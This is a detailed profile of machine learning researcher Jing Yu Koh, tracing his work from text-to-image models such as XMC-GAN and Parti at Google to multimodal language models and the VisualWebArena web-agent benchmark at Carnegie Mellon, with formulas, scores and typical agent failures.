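# Jing Yu Koh: from image generation at Google Research to web and computer-use agents at Carnegie Mellon

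## Education, positions and collaborators

Jing Yu Koh is a machine learning researcher who works on systems that combine language with images. He studied in Singapore, spent his first years after university at Google Research, and then began a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh under Daniel Fried and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. At Google he helped build models that generate pictures from written descriptions, including XMC-GAN and Parti. At Carnegie Mellon he first extended language models to take in and produce images, in projects such as GILL. He then turned to agents, programs that carry out tasks on websites and computers, and worked on VisualWebArena, a test for such agents.

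### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text and can then answer questions, write and follow instructions. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Researchers can train one from scratch or attach parts that handle images to a finished language model. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023) took the second approach in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*. They froze the language model, leaving its internal weights as earlier training had set them, and trained only linear layers at its input and output. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and is about the simplest component a network can have. Freezing the model preserves what it learned from text, including its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples, and leaves far less to train.

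A web agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a user's request by clicking, typing and navigating on websites. Suppose a user asks it to add the cheapest blue kettle in an online shop to the shopping cart. The program sends the model the request and a screenshot of the shop's front page. The model outputs some reasoning and one action, such as typing "kettle" into the search box. The program performs that action and sends the model a new screenshot. The model's next action might be to tick a filter for blue, and the one after that to sort by price. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a step limit.

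A computer-use agent runs the same loop on a whole computer, through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026) point out that the agent sees only part of the machine's state at any moment. Files, background processes and other browser tabs are out of view, and something that was visible ten steps ago may no longer be there.

Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld, for instance, has 369 tasks on a computer running the Ubuntu operating system, and scripts check whether the agent met each task's requirements. The success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes fully, so an agent gets no credit for completing part of a task. Koh and colleagues report OSWorld success rates of 72.4% for people and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model.

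Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. An agent uses more of it when it takes more steps, explores several possible actions before choosing one, or runs as several copies at once.

Image generation needs a different kind of score, since a picture of a kettle has no single right answer. A common choice is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network converts a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones into lists of numerical features. FID then compares the two sets:

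FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and the generated images, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are covariance matrices describing how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give an FID of zero. FID compares whole sets of images, so a model can have a good FID and still produce an image that doesn't match its description.

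### From Singapore to Pittsburgh

Koh finished his undergraduate degree at the Singapore University of Technology and Design in 2019. He then joined Google as an AI Resident, part of the company's research training programme, and later became a research engineer at Google Research. These details come from a short biography that accompanied his talk *Grounded Visual Generation* in a Microsoft summer series. The biography is undated, but another talk in the series covered MDETR, an image-and-text model from 2021, so Koh had probably become an engineer by about the middle of that year.

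Koh most likely started the PhD in fall 2022. Fried joined Carnegie Mellon that fall, according to *Daniel Fried*, a speaker biography on the conference-talk platform Underline. The code repository for Koh's first paper with Fried and Salakhutdinov dates from 27 January 2023, according to the open-source index Ecosyste.ms, and a paper like that takes some months to produce. Koh could have enrolled earlier under Salakhutdinov alone, but a much earlier start is unlikely because Parti, which Koh worked on as a Google researcher, came out only in June 2022.

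Koh seems not to have graduated yet. On a June 2026 paper, he and his colleagues all gave Carnegie Mellon as their affiliation. If he started in autumn 2022, he was then near the end of his fourth year, which is early to finish an American PhD in this field. *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* (2026), a list that appears to cover the Machine Learning Department, includes six dissertations from 2026, none of them by Koh. This is weak evidence, because the list is a copy on an outside website that may lag behind the university's own, and a student can defend a thesis at any time of year. The affiliation on the June paper is stronger evidence, though it would not reveal a part-time post elsewhere or a move since then.

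### Which department

Koh's own accounts suggest that his PhD at Carnegie Mellon is in machine learning, though some descriptions place him in the Language Technologies Institute, part of the university's School of Computer Science. On GitHub (username kohjingyu), he describes himself as an "ML PhD student at CMU". His profile in Jane Street's *Meet the 2024 Graduate Research Fellowship Award Recipients* has "Machine Learning PhD student", and the capital letters suggest the name of a degree programme rather than just a subject.

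The confusion probably comes from Fried's appointment. In his curriculum vitae, Fried (2024) lists himself in the Language Technologies Institute from 2022 and names Koh among his PhD students, with Salakhutdinov as the other adviser. Someone who read only that list could easily assign Koh to Fried's institute. Salakhutdinov, however, is a professor in the Machine Learning Department, according to *Ruslan Salakhutdinov*, a profile from the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab.

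An adviser's department does not determine the student's. Dhingra, now a professor at Duke University, took a PhD in Language Technologies at Carnegie Mellon with Salakhutdinov as one of two advisers, so students there do cross between the two departments, though he crossed in the opposite direction from Koh. Koh's department is more likely Machine Learning. The evidence is two of his own descriptions of himself rather than a university record, but he is unlikely to have named the wrong programme in both.

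### The Jane Street fellowship and a stated goal

In 2024 Koh won a Graduate Research Fellowship from the trading firm Jane Street, which gives the award to doctoral students in computer science, mathematics, physics or statistics. According to Jane Street's *Graduate Research Fellowship*, which describes the terms from around the time of Koh's award, the firm pays a fellow's full tuition and fees for the coming academic year, plus a $45,000 stipend for living costs. Every finalist, including the fellows, also gets $5,000. Fellows may give a talk at the firm's office but don't have to, and their research need not relate to trading. Applicants already in a PhD programme must have at least a year left, which is consistent with Koh having started a PhD in 2022.

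More than 800 people applied for the Jane Street fellowship, and the firm invited 40 to a ceremony in New York, according to UC Riverside's *CSE Student Awarded an Honorable Mention for the Jane Street Graduate Research* (2024). Jane Street lists eight fellows, 17 finalists and 15 honorable mentions, which also total 40. Koh was one of the eight fellows, who made up about 1% of applicants. Most of the others work far from his field, on subjects such as cosmology, number theory and algebraic geometry, and the firm asks for research statements that technically minded non-specialists can follow. The fellowship is therefore good evidence that Koh impressed a strong general jury, but it doesn't show how specialists in web agents judge his work.

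The profile also lists his field as grounded language understanding, meaning language tied to something outside the text, such as a picture or a button on a screen. His stated long-term goal is to build multimodal agents (language models that handle images and other data as well as text) that can "automate any task on the computer". This goal is much broader than his published work at the time, because "any task" includes desktop programs, files and jobs that last for hours. His two 2023 papers with Fried and Salakhutdinov were about language models that handle images and did not involve agents, and VisualWebArena, published in 2024, covered only websites.

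### Collaborators at Google

In his Microsoft talk, Koh grouped his Google work under three aims: using a person's attention to guide image generation, making generated images match the text more closely, and building models of physical spaces. His colleagues worked on similar topics. The publication index Rankless lists Jason Baldridge, Honglak Lee and Yinfei Yang among his co-authors. Baldridge is a computational linguist with a long interest in connecting language to images and places. Lee works on deep learning, especially how networks learn useful representations of data. Yang works on embeddings, which represent sentences or images as lists of numbers so that those with similar meanings are close together.

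Koh worked on XMC-GAN with Jason Baldridge, Honglak Lee, Yinfei Yang and Han Zhang. Zhang specialises in generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Jiahui Yu, who researches large image-and-text models, was first author of Parti, with Koh, Zhang, Yang and Baldridge among the co-authors.

### Collaborators at Carnegie Mellon

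Fried works on natural language processing. On his homepage, he describes a recurring interest in pragmatics, which views language as something people use in context to affect their listener, and in letting people use language to get computers to do useful things. He has also held a research post at Meta. His interests overlapped with Koh's before they worked together. He lists papers he co-authored in 2018 and 2019 on vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent follows written directions through a space it sees in images. Koh's work at Google on models of physical spaces supported similar tasks.

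Salakhutdinov has a different background, in statistical machine learning, with interests in deep learning, probabilistic models and large-scale optimization. He has since worked on agents too. In *Multimodal AI Agents*, a talk at a summit on generative AI, Salakhutdinov (2025) presented VisualWebArena and an algorithm that searches among possible actions while the agent is running.

Graham Neubig and Shuyan Zhou connect Koh to WebArena, an earlier benchmark that runs web agents on self-hosted versions of realistic sites, including a shop and a discussion forum. Neubig is a natural language processing researcher who has written papers with Fried on code generation and on how language models use software tools. Zhou, whose doctoral committee included Fried, worked with Neubig and Fried on code generation. She and Frank Xu shared the lead on WebArena, and Koh was not a co-author. *VisualWebArena*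 (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) added tasks that depend on seeing images. Zhou, Neubig, Fried and Robert Lo worked on both papers, so Koh came to web agents with much of the groundwork in place. Koh led the visual extension and is its sole first author, followed by five people whom Fried marks as equal contributors.

Lawrence Jang was one of those five. Jang has bachelor's and master's degrees from Carnegie Mellon, has worked with Salakhutdinov in the Machine Learning Department since August 2023, by Jang's own account, and has been a visiting researcher at Meta. Jang works mainly on benchmarks for agents, and was first author of VideoWebArena, in which agents need to understand videos to complete web tasks, and a co-author of Windows Agent Arena, which tests agents on Windows. Jang and Koh shared the lead on *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long web tasks. Their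 names come first on the paper and are marked with an asterisk, the usual sign of equal contribution. The only other authors are Fried and Salakhutdinov.

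## Google Research: generating images and simulated indoor scenes

Each of the three aims in Koh's Microsoft talk corresponded to a system. TReCS used a person's attention directly by placing objects where the person had moved a mouse. XMC-GAN made images match the text more closely, and Pathdreamer modeled physical space by predicting how unvisited parts of a building look. Parti, the largest of these projects, continued the work on language, probably after the talk.

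Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, were already overtaking generative adversarial networks (GANs) by 2022. Today's generators follow long descriptions and spell words in images far more reliably than any system described here.

### TReCS: descriptions with mouse traces

Most datasets for this kind of work pair a photo with a short caption. For the Localized Narratives dataset, people described a photo aloud while moving a mouse pointer over the things they mentioned. The descriptions are about 42 words per image, four times the usual length, and the pointer's movements give a rough position for each phrase.

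*Text-to-Image Generation Grounded by Fine-Grained User Attention* (Koh, Baldridge and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that turns these narratives into images in four stages. A language model labels every word with a kind of object, such as person or snow. Another network finds training photos that match the narrative, and the system picks object outlines in those photos that overlap well with the mouse trace. It then arranges the outlines on a canvas, foreground over background. Finally, a GAN converts the canvas into a realistic image.

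People judged the TReCS image more realistic than one from AttnGAN, an earlier system, for 77% of 1,000 narratives. TReCS had a smaller lead on matching the text, 52.4% to 32.0%, and the rest were ties or failures. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that TReCS had an advantage because AttnGAN received the words but not the traces. Koh was first author and did the work as an AI Resident.

### XMC-GAN: matching images to words

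XMC-GAN generated images from sentences, without mouse traces or outlines. In a Google blog post, Zhang and Koh (2021) called sentences a more intuitive and flexible input. *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* by Zhang, Koh and colleagues (2021) lists Koh, who was still a resident, and Han Zhang as equal contributors.

The generator starts from random numbers and a numerical summary of the sentence, and expands them into a 16 × 16 grid of features. As the grid grows into a full image, the generator adjusts each region separately. It averages the features of the caption's words, giving most weight to the words closest to what the region already contains, and uses the average to rescale and shift the region:

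h′ⱼ = γⱼ · (hⱼ − μ)/σ + βⱼ

Here hⱼ stands for the features of region j, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the features. The scale γⱼ and shift βⱼ depend on the random numbers, the sentence and the word average. The words "dog" and "beach" in a caption can therefore change different parts of the image.

The discriminator distinguishes real images from generated ones and also converts images and their regions into features that the program can compare with the text. It learns this comparison only from real images, because images generated early in training are often unrecognisable and would make the comparison less reliable.

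The comparison enters training through a contrastive loss, a penalty that falls as an image becomes more similar to its own caption than to other captions. For image xᵢ in a batch of M image-caption pairs, it is:

L = −log [ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), g(sᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), g(sⱼ))/τ) ]

The functions f and g convert the image and a caption s into vectors, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The sum runs over all M captions. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose there are two captions, τ is 0.1, and the image's similarity is 0.5 to the right caption and 0.3 to the wrong one. The fraction is then about 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. If the similarities were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

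XMC-GAN applies the same idea to image regions and individual words, and to a generated image and the real photo that shares its caption. Training the generator to match the text also made its images more realistic. In tests with a smaller version, FID fell from 39.28 without any contrastive loss to 19.25 with the sentence loss, and to 14.25 when the word loss was added.

On MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned everyday photos, the full model lowered the best FID from 24.70 to 9.33. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rank images from four models. XMC-GAN's images came first in 77.3% of comparisons for realism and 74.1% for matching the text, while the runner-up's published share of first places was below 10%. On the longer Localized Narratives descriptions, XMC-GAN lowered the best FID from 48.70, set by Koh's own TReCS, to 14.12. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025)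 covers both systems, TReCS for its use of outlines and XMC-GAN for its losses.

### Parti: drawing as translation

Parti treats image generation like machine translation, with a description as the source and a sequence of image tokens as the target. Text tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Images have no such list, so a model has to learn one.

The tool for this is ViT-VQGAN, from *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021), on which Koh is third of ten authors. Its encoder divides a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, each 8 × 8 pixels. It converts each patch into a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The image becomes 1,024 whole numbers, each identifying a codebook entry, and a decoder can approximately redraw the image from them.

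In a blog post about the method, Yu and Koh (2022) explain that shrinking each vector from 768 numbers to 32 or 8 before the lookup improved use of the codebook. When neither system filtered out poor samples, a generator trained on these tokens had an FID of 4.17 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, compared with 17.04 for the older VQGAN.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, paired this tokenizer with a model of up to 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The model assigns a probability to a whole image y by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

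p(y | text) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, text)

One test prompt describes van Gogh's *The Starry Night* in 67 words without naming it, from a "fuzzy and bright yellow crescent moon" down to a village and rolling hills. Parti splits the prompt into 92 text tokens, and the encoder turns them into vectors. The decoder then assigns a probability to each of the codebook's 8,192 entries, and the program samples one as the first image token. It feeds that token back in and repeats until it has 1,024 image tokens. These run row by row, so the tokens for the sky come before those for the village.

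At each step the program also computes scores as if there were no prompt, and combines the two sets:

score = s(no prompt) + λ [s(prompt) − s(no prompt)]

A λ above 1 exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. ViT-VQGAN's decoder then turns the tokens into a 256 × 256 image, which another network can enlarge to 1,024 × 1,024. In the paper's experiments, Parti produced 16 images per prompt, and a separate model ranked them by how well they matched the prompt.

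Parti scored a zero-shot FID of 7.23 on MS-COCO, meaning it had not trained on that dataset. Imagen, a Google diffusion model from the same spring, scored 7.27, practically a tie. Real photos picked at random from the MS-COCO training set, without regard to the captions, get a better score of 2.47, so the human comparisons are more informative. People preferred Parti to XMC-GAN about nine times in ten on both realism and matching the text, even though XMC-GAN had trained on MS-COCO.

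### What scaling changed, and what still failed

Yu and colleagues trained Parti at four sizes. FID improved from 14.10 at 350 million parameters to 10.71 at 750 million, 8.10 at 3 billion and 7.23 at 20 billion. The last increase in size changed FID only a little but improved results on harder prompts. When the prompt was for a blue Porsche 356, the 3-billion model produced a clean-looking car that never existed, and only the largest model produced the right one. The largest model was also better at writing words on signs. However, its images in van Gogh's style were mostly variations on *The Starry Night*, while the 3-billion model's were more diverse.

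To test the models on more than everyday photos, the team wrote PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 English prompts. Each has one of 12 subject categories and one of 11 kinds of difficulty, such as quantity, perspective or imagination ("a toaster shaking hands with a microwave"). On this set, people preferred the 20-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion one in 56.8% of cases for realism and 62.7% for matching the text. Google's project page gives 63.2% and 75.9% for that comparison, but in the paper those figures come from a comparison with a system that retrieves existing photos. The paper's account is more detailed and probably right, which would make the gain from 3 to 20 billion parameters smaller than the project page suggests.

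The paper describes several of Parti's failures. Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind, but the eight best-ranked images for "ten red apples" had 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 apples. Its placement of objects to the left or right was usually random. When asked for a plate with no bananas, it drew bananas, and it made baseballs yellow when they were next to tennis balls. To get an image of a horse riding an astronaut, the team had to avoid the word "riding". WordsEye, a rule-based program from 2001, could handle counting, negation and position precisely, though its images were less realistic and covered a much narrower range of scenes.

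The author notes list Koh as one of eight core contributors among the 17 authors. Google released the prompts but withheld the model, code and training data because of concerns about bias and deepfakes.

### Pathdreamer: predicting unseen rooms

Koh was first author of *Pathdreamer: A World Model for Indoor Navigation*. Pathdreamer is a world model, a network that predicts what an agent would observe if it moved. It was an attempt to let navigation programs guess what lies beyond a doorway, as people often can. In a Google blog post, Koh and Anderson (2021) give the example of someone who sees a dining area in an unfamiliar house and can predict roughly where the kitchen is.

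Koh, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained Pathdreamer on 360° images from Matterport3D, a collection of 3D scans of 90 buildings. The input is one or more of these images, along with the distance to each point and a label for each object. Pathdreamer places the points in a 3D model and projects them onto the view from a new position. Anything hidden from the original camera leaves a gap. One network fills in the missing distances and labels, using random numbers so that it can produce several plausible rooms behind the same doorway. A GAN then turns this layout into a realistic image. For longer routes, the program adds each prediction to the 3D model, which helps keep the views consistent.

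The most useful test of Pathdreamer's predictions had an agent follow written directions in an unfamiliar building. The agent compared possible routes up to three steps ahead, using a model that scores how well the views along a route fit the directions. It reached the goal 59.3% of the time with real views of the places ahead, 50.4% with Pathdreamer's predictions, and 40.6% with the current view repeated. The predictions gave about half the benefit of real views. The agent still had a map of the positions it could move to, so Pathdreamer only had to supply the views. Its images got worse with distance, and in one published example they broke down after 8.6 metres.

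In *Simple and Effective Synthesis of Indoor 3D Scenes*, Koh, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) replaced the two stages with a single GAN that fills the gaps directly. It needed no object labels, so it could also learn from ordinary video tours of houses. Randomly hiding up to 75% of the input during training improved results in new buildings. People preferred the new model's images to Pathdreamer's in 60% of comparisons, and FID for a single step in unseen buildings improved from 27.2 to 19.6.

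Pathdreamer was still better over several steps in buildings from its training data, and the simpler model's output was less varied because it dropped the random layouts. For an agent in a new building, image quality probably matters more than either of these advantages. Koh and Harsh Agrawal contributed equally to this paper, which lists Koh as having moved to Carnegie Mellon.

### A New Path: millions of synthetic directions

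The single-stage scene model was then used in a larger effort to train navigation agents. Directions written by people are expensive to collect, so Kamath, Anderson and colleagues (2022) used synthetic ones in *A New Path*. They took 491 scanned buildings from the Gibson dataset and trained a network to predict where a person could walk between camera positions. The program picked three positions at random and found the shortest route through them. A model called Marky then generated directions for the route in English, Hindi and Telugu. This produced 3.2 million pairs of directions and routes, and a million existing pairs from Matterport3D brought the total to 4.2 million.

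The agent learned by imitation to predict the next move on the correct route at each step, given the directions, the current view and its past views and moves. It then trained further on directions from people. Koh's scene model added variety by redrawing some Matterport3D views from positions up to 1.5 metres away.

On the Room-across-Room benchmark, the agent raised the best score from 71.1 to 79.1 in buildings it had trained on and from 64.6 to 66.8 in new ones. These scores measure how closely the agent's path follows the intended one. Its success rate at reaching the goal in new buildings barely rose, from 60.4% to 60.7%, compared with 93.9% for people.

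The synthetic directions accounted for most of the improvement over training on human directions alone. Before the final training on human directions, adding Marky's Matterport3D directions raised the success rate in unseen validation buildings from 23.2% to 50.2%. The redrawn views added about six points when the training data came only from Matterport3D, but only 0.3 points once the Gibson buildings were included, probably because new buildings already supply new viewpoints. Koh is fourth of nine authors, and Aishwarya Kamath and Peter Anderson are marked as equal contributors. Kamath and colleagues credit a 2018 paper led by Fried with first showing that synthetic directions could help an agent follow human ones.

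## First PhD projects: language models with images, then a web benchmark

Parti had up to 20 billion parameters and took a large company's resources to train. For his first PhD project, Koh trained about 5.5 million parameters in one day on a single graphics processor. He could do this because he started from two already trained models, one for text and one for images, and trained only the connections between them.

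### FROMAGe: finding images for a conversation

Koh and colleagues called the result FROMAGe, short for Frozen Retrieval Over Multimodal Data for Autoregressive Generation. It combines OPT, an open language model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, with CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. FROMAGe relies on an earlier finding that a linear map can roughly translate between the features of separately trained vision and language models.

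One linear layer converts CLIP's summary of an image into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same size as the vector for a word. OPT can then process the image as if it were one more word in the text. To train this layer, the program gives OPT an image followed by its caption, and applies a penalty when OPT assigns the caption's words a low probability:

L(caption) = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | vW, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Here v is CLIP's vector for the image, W is the linear layer, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the caption's tokens.

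For output, the team added a token to OPT's vocabulary that marks where an image belongs. During training it follows every caption, so OPT's internal state there reflects the whole caption. Two more linear layers convert that state and CLIP's image vector into lists of 256 numbers each for comparison. The team trained these layers with a contrastive loss like XMC-GAN's, here comparing each caption with all the images in the batch. A matching loss compares each image with all the captions, and training minimises the sum of all three losses. When FROMAGe produces the image token in a conversation, it retrieves the most similar image from its collection.

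The training data were 3.1 million captioned images from the Conceptual Captions dataset. DeepMind had trained Flamingo, a much larger vision-language model, on 1,535 of Google's AI chips for 15 days.

FROMAGe did best on long inputs. In one test, a model had to find the last picture of a five-picture story. Given only the last caption, CLIP's first choice was right 11.9% of the time and FROMAGe's 11.3%. Given all five captions, CLIP fell to 5.9% while FROMAGe rose slightly to 11.9%. CLIP often seems to have picked pictures from earlier in the story, because excluding those raised its score to 8.8%. With the same exclusion, FROMAGe scored 13.2%, and 18.2% when it also received the four earlier pictures.

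The team also used Visual Dialog, a dataset of conversations in which one person asks questions about a picture and another answers. FROMAGe picked the right picture from the conversation 20.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for CLIP. It was less impressive at answering the questions. Its first choice among 100 answers was right 17.6% of the time, compared with 14.6% for ESPER, a model requiring similar resources. But on a measure that scores the whole ranking, FROMAGe got 16.5, while ESPER got 22.3 and Flamingo got 52.0.

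Freezing OPT improved accuracy as well as reducing the compute needed for training. When the team let its weights change, accuracy on the story test fell from 12.8% to 6.2%, and accuracy at choosing answers fell from 14.6% to 1.0%.

FROMAGe often failed to produce the image token, probably because OPT had learned only from text. Multiplying the token's score by 1.3 to 1.5 partly fixed this. More fundamentally, FROMAGe could only show existing images, so it did badly on fantastical prompts like those the Parti team had written.

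### GILL: generating images as well

Four months later, *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov, 2023) introduced GILL, a system that connects the same language model to Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator.

Stable Diffusion has its own text encoder, which converts a prompt into 77 vectors that guide the image. GILL bypasses it. The language model produces eight image tokens, and a small network called GILLMapper converts the model's internal states at those tokens into 77 vectors of the kind Stable Diffusion expects. GILLMapper learns by imitating the original encoder:

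L(generation) = ‖ f(h₁, …, h₈, q₁, …, q₇₇) − T(y) ‖²

Here f is GILLMapper, the h's are the language model's states, and T(y) is the original encoder's output for caption y. The q's are learned vectors, one for each GILLMapper output. The team could calculate T(y) for every caption in advance, so they never had to run the image generator during training. They trained 50 million parameters in two days on two graphics processors.

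GILL also has to choose whether to retrieve an image or generate one. To collect examples, the team showed five people a retrieved photo and a generated image for each of the 1,632 PartiPrompts, then kept the roughly 900 prompts on which at least four agreed. A photo was better for "the geyser Old Faithful", while a statue of Anubis flying over a city on Mars needed a generated image. The linear classifier trained on these choices is the weakest part of GILL. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.547, compared with 0.451 for random choice and 0.851 for people.

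Suppose a user sends a photo of a corgi and asks for a costume idea. CLIP and a linear layer convert the photo into four vectors, which go into the language model with the question. The model suggests an astronaut and produces the first image token, and the program then adds the other seven. The classifier selects generation over retrieval because the collection has no good match. GILLMapper produces its 77 vectors, and Stable Diffusion takes about 3.5 seconds to turn them into a picture of a corgi in a spacesuit. The dog probably won't look like the user's, because four vectors hold little detail. If the user then asks to see Old Faithful, the classifier should select retrieval, which takes less than a thousandth of a second.

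To compare GILL with Stable Diffusion alone, the team measured how similar each generated image was to the real one, using CLIP's features. Higher is better:

| Input | Stable Diffusion | GILL |
|---|---|---|
| Story, last caption only | 0.592 | 0.581 |
| Story, five captions | 0.598 | 0.612 |
| Story, five captions and four images | cannot take images | 0.641 |
| Dialogue, 1 round | 0.552 | 0.528 |
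| Dialogue, 5 rounds | 0.629 | 0.621 |
| Dialogue, 10 rounds | 0.622 | 0.645 |

Stable Diffusion was better on short inputs, but GILL overtook it at seven rounds of dialogue. Koh and colleagues credit the language model's better handling of long text. Part of the reason may simply be that Stable Diffusion never processed the later rounds, because its encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which six or seven questions with answers could fill. GILL's ability to use earlier images is a clearer advantage. It did much better with two captions and one image from a story than with five captions and no images.

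For ordinary captions there was no reason to prefer GILL. Its FID on MS-COCO was 12.2, compared with 9.22 for Stable Diffusion alone.

### Why Koh turned to agents

Koh doesn't seem to have published a personal account of why he moved from images to agents, so the best evidence is the VisualWebArena paper. In it, Koh and his colleagues describe automating routine computer tasks as a long-standing goal of AI research. They argue that an agent that can't see will miss much of what it needs, because people design websites for human eyes. This fits the goal in Koh's Jane Street profile.

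Another hint is in the acknowledgements for FROMAGe, which mention a gift from Google for "Action, Task, and User Journey Modeling", so the group already had money for research on computer tasks before Koh published on agents. The abstract of a 2025 talk by Koh's adviser, Salakhutdinov, describes agents that complete multi-step tasks "much like human assistants", but that is Salakhutdinov's view, and he gave it after Koh had moved to agents.

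Commercial models probably influenced the timing too. By late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V could take images and text together, so there was less need to attach vision to a text model. It was still unclear whether a model like GPT-4V could do anything useful on a website. Koh's earlier work had prepared him to study part of this question, since a quarter of VisualWebArena's tasks include an image in the request.

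### VisualWebArena: sites, actions and labelled screenshots

WebArena has 812 tasks across sites that include a shop, a forum, a map and a code-hosting service, according to *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026). WebArena's original agents worked from the accessibility tree, a text outline of a page that screen readers also use. The outline might give a shirt's name and price but not its colour, so an agent asked to order a green polo shirt would have to guess. WebArena's tasks didn't test for this problem.

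VisualWebArena has 910 new tasks, all of which need visual understanding. *WALT* counts 466 tasks on a shop, 234 on a classifieds site and 210 on a forum. The shop and forum come from WebArena, with products from Amazon and posts from Reddit. Koh's team built the classifieds site from 65,955 Craigslist listings and replaced the personal details. Researchers run all three sites on their own machines, so the content doesn't change as it would on the live web.

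Six graduate students, all co-authors, wrote task templates and filled in the blanks to make several tasks from each. They included 46 impossible tasks, for which the agent has to stop and explain why it can't continue.

At each step the agent receives the page's address, the open tabs and some version of the page. It can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, manage tabs, move between pages, or stop and give an answer.

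Models in 2023 were poor at giving the exact screen coordinates of a button, so the team adapted a method called Set-of-Marks, in which a script draws a numbered box around everything on the page that the agent can use. The model receives this labelled screenshot and a list of the numbered items, and can answer with "click [31]" instead of coordinates.

### One task from request to score

One shopping task comes with a photo of a man in a green polo shirt and the request "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list." A successful run could go as follows:

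1. The model receives the photo and a labelled screenshot of the shop. It identifies the shirt and types "green polo shirt" into the numbered search box.
2. The program returns a labelled page of results. The model picks a shirt that looks right and clicks its number.
3. On the product page, the model clicks the number on "Add to Wish List".
4. The model issues the stop action.

The scoring code then opens the wish list and finds the product photo. It passes the photo to BLIP-2, a separate vision-language model, with two questions: is this a polo shirt, and is this shirt green? The agent scores 1 if both answers are yes and 0 otherwise. This lets the code accept any suitable shirt without a list of every correct product.

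For other tasks, such as "Buy the least expensive red blanket", the code checks the latest order for a particular product number and the word "Red". When the task is a question, the code compares the agent's answer with a stored one, or uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether the two mean the same. It can also measure how similar two images are, for instance when the agent has to post a given picture.

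### First scores and typical failures

The best agent in the main experiments, GPT-4V with labelled screenshots, completed 16.4% of the tasks. Seven college students completed 88.7% of a sample of 230 tasks. GPT-4 completed 7.25% with only the text outline. Adding automatic image captions raised this to 12.75%, and GPT-4V with ordinary screenshots reached 15.05%.

Captions therefore improved scores more than the labels did. The labels helped GPT-4V on the forum (12.4% to 17.1%) and slightly on the classifieds site, but not in the shop, and they didn't help Google's Gemini Pro. The open models all scored below 2%.

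Many failures had little to do with vision:

- **Giving up early.** An agent asked to order chocolate bars found the right product but stopped because the button to buy it was just below the visible part of the page.
- **Undoing its own work.** An agent put a poster on the wish list, then removed it because the page's text didn't mention the waves it had been asked for.
- **Repeating itself.** An agent had to add South Korea's country code to a phone number. It kept typing the corrected number after the old one instead of replacing it, until it ran out of steps.

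Every agent failed some tasks that looked easy. When asked for the red product in the second row, GPT-4V clicked a blue tablecloth in the first row. The success rate was 30.1% on tasks that were easy in both actions and vision, and 8.9% on tasks that were hard in both.

When people failed, it was mostly because they gave up on a search after five to ten minutes or made a careless mistake, such as putting an item in the cart instead of on the wish list. Koh and colleagues suggested that strong agents could eventually beat people on such tasks.

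### How far agents have closed the gap

Koh later used VisualWebArena to test his work on tree search and on attacks against agents. Scores on the benchmark rose quickly from the 19.8% that GPT-4o reached with the original method in 2024. By June 2026, the best result in a comparison in *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) was 52.9%, from an agent using GPT-5. The paper's own system reached 48.7% with small open models. These results close about half of the original gap between agents and people.

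Much of the gain came from the software around the models. The 52.9% agent, described in *WALT* (2025), turns a website's functions, such as search, into tools the model can call directly. WebChallenger explores each site before the tasks begin and saves a map of it. On a smaller set of WebArena tasks, Hwang and colleagues found that the same open model scored 19.4% in a basic setup and 58.8% in theirs. Both agents could prepare for the sites beforehand, which an agent on an unfamiliar site couldn't do.

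The 52.9% probably understates what agents could do by late 2026, since GPT-5 dates from 2025. On the older WebArena, agents have already reached human level. *cotomi Act* (2026) describes an agent that completed 80.4% of the 179 tasks used in WebArena's human study, where people completed 78.2%. Three annotators checked every result by hand because the automatic scoring was unreliable.

### Problems with the benchmark

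VisualWebArena's automatic scoring has errors too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 runs that the benchmark had marked as failures and judged that three had succeeded. If the same share of failures was mis-scored for the agent that scored 52.9%, its real success rate would be about 59%. This estimate is rough because 23 runs is a small sample and other agents may fail in different ways.

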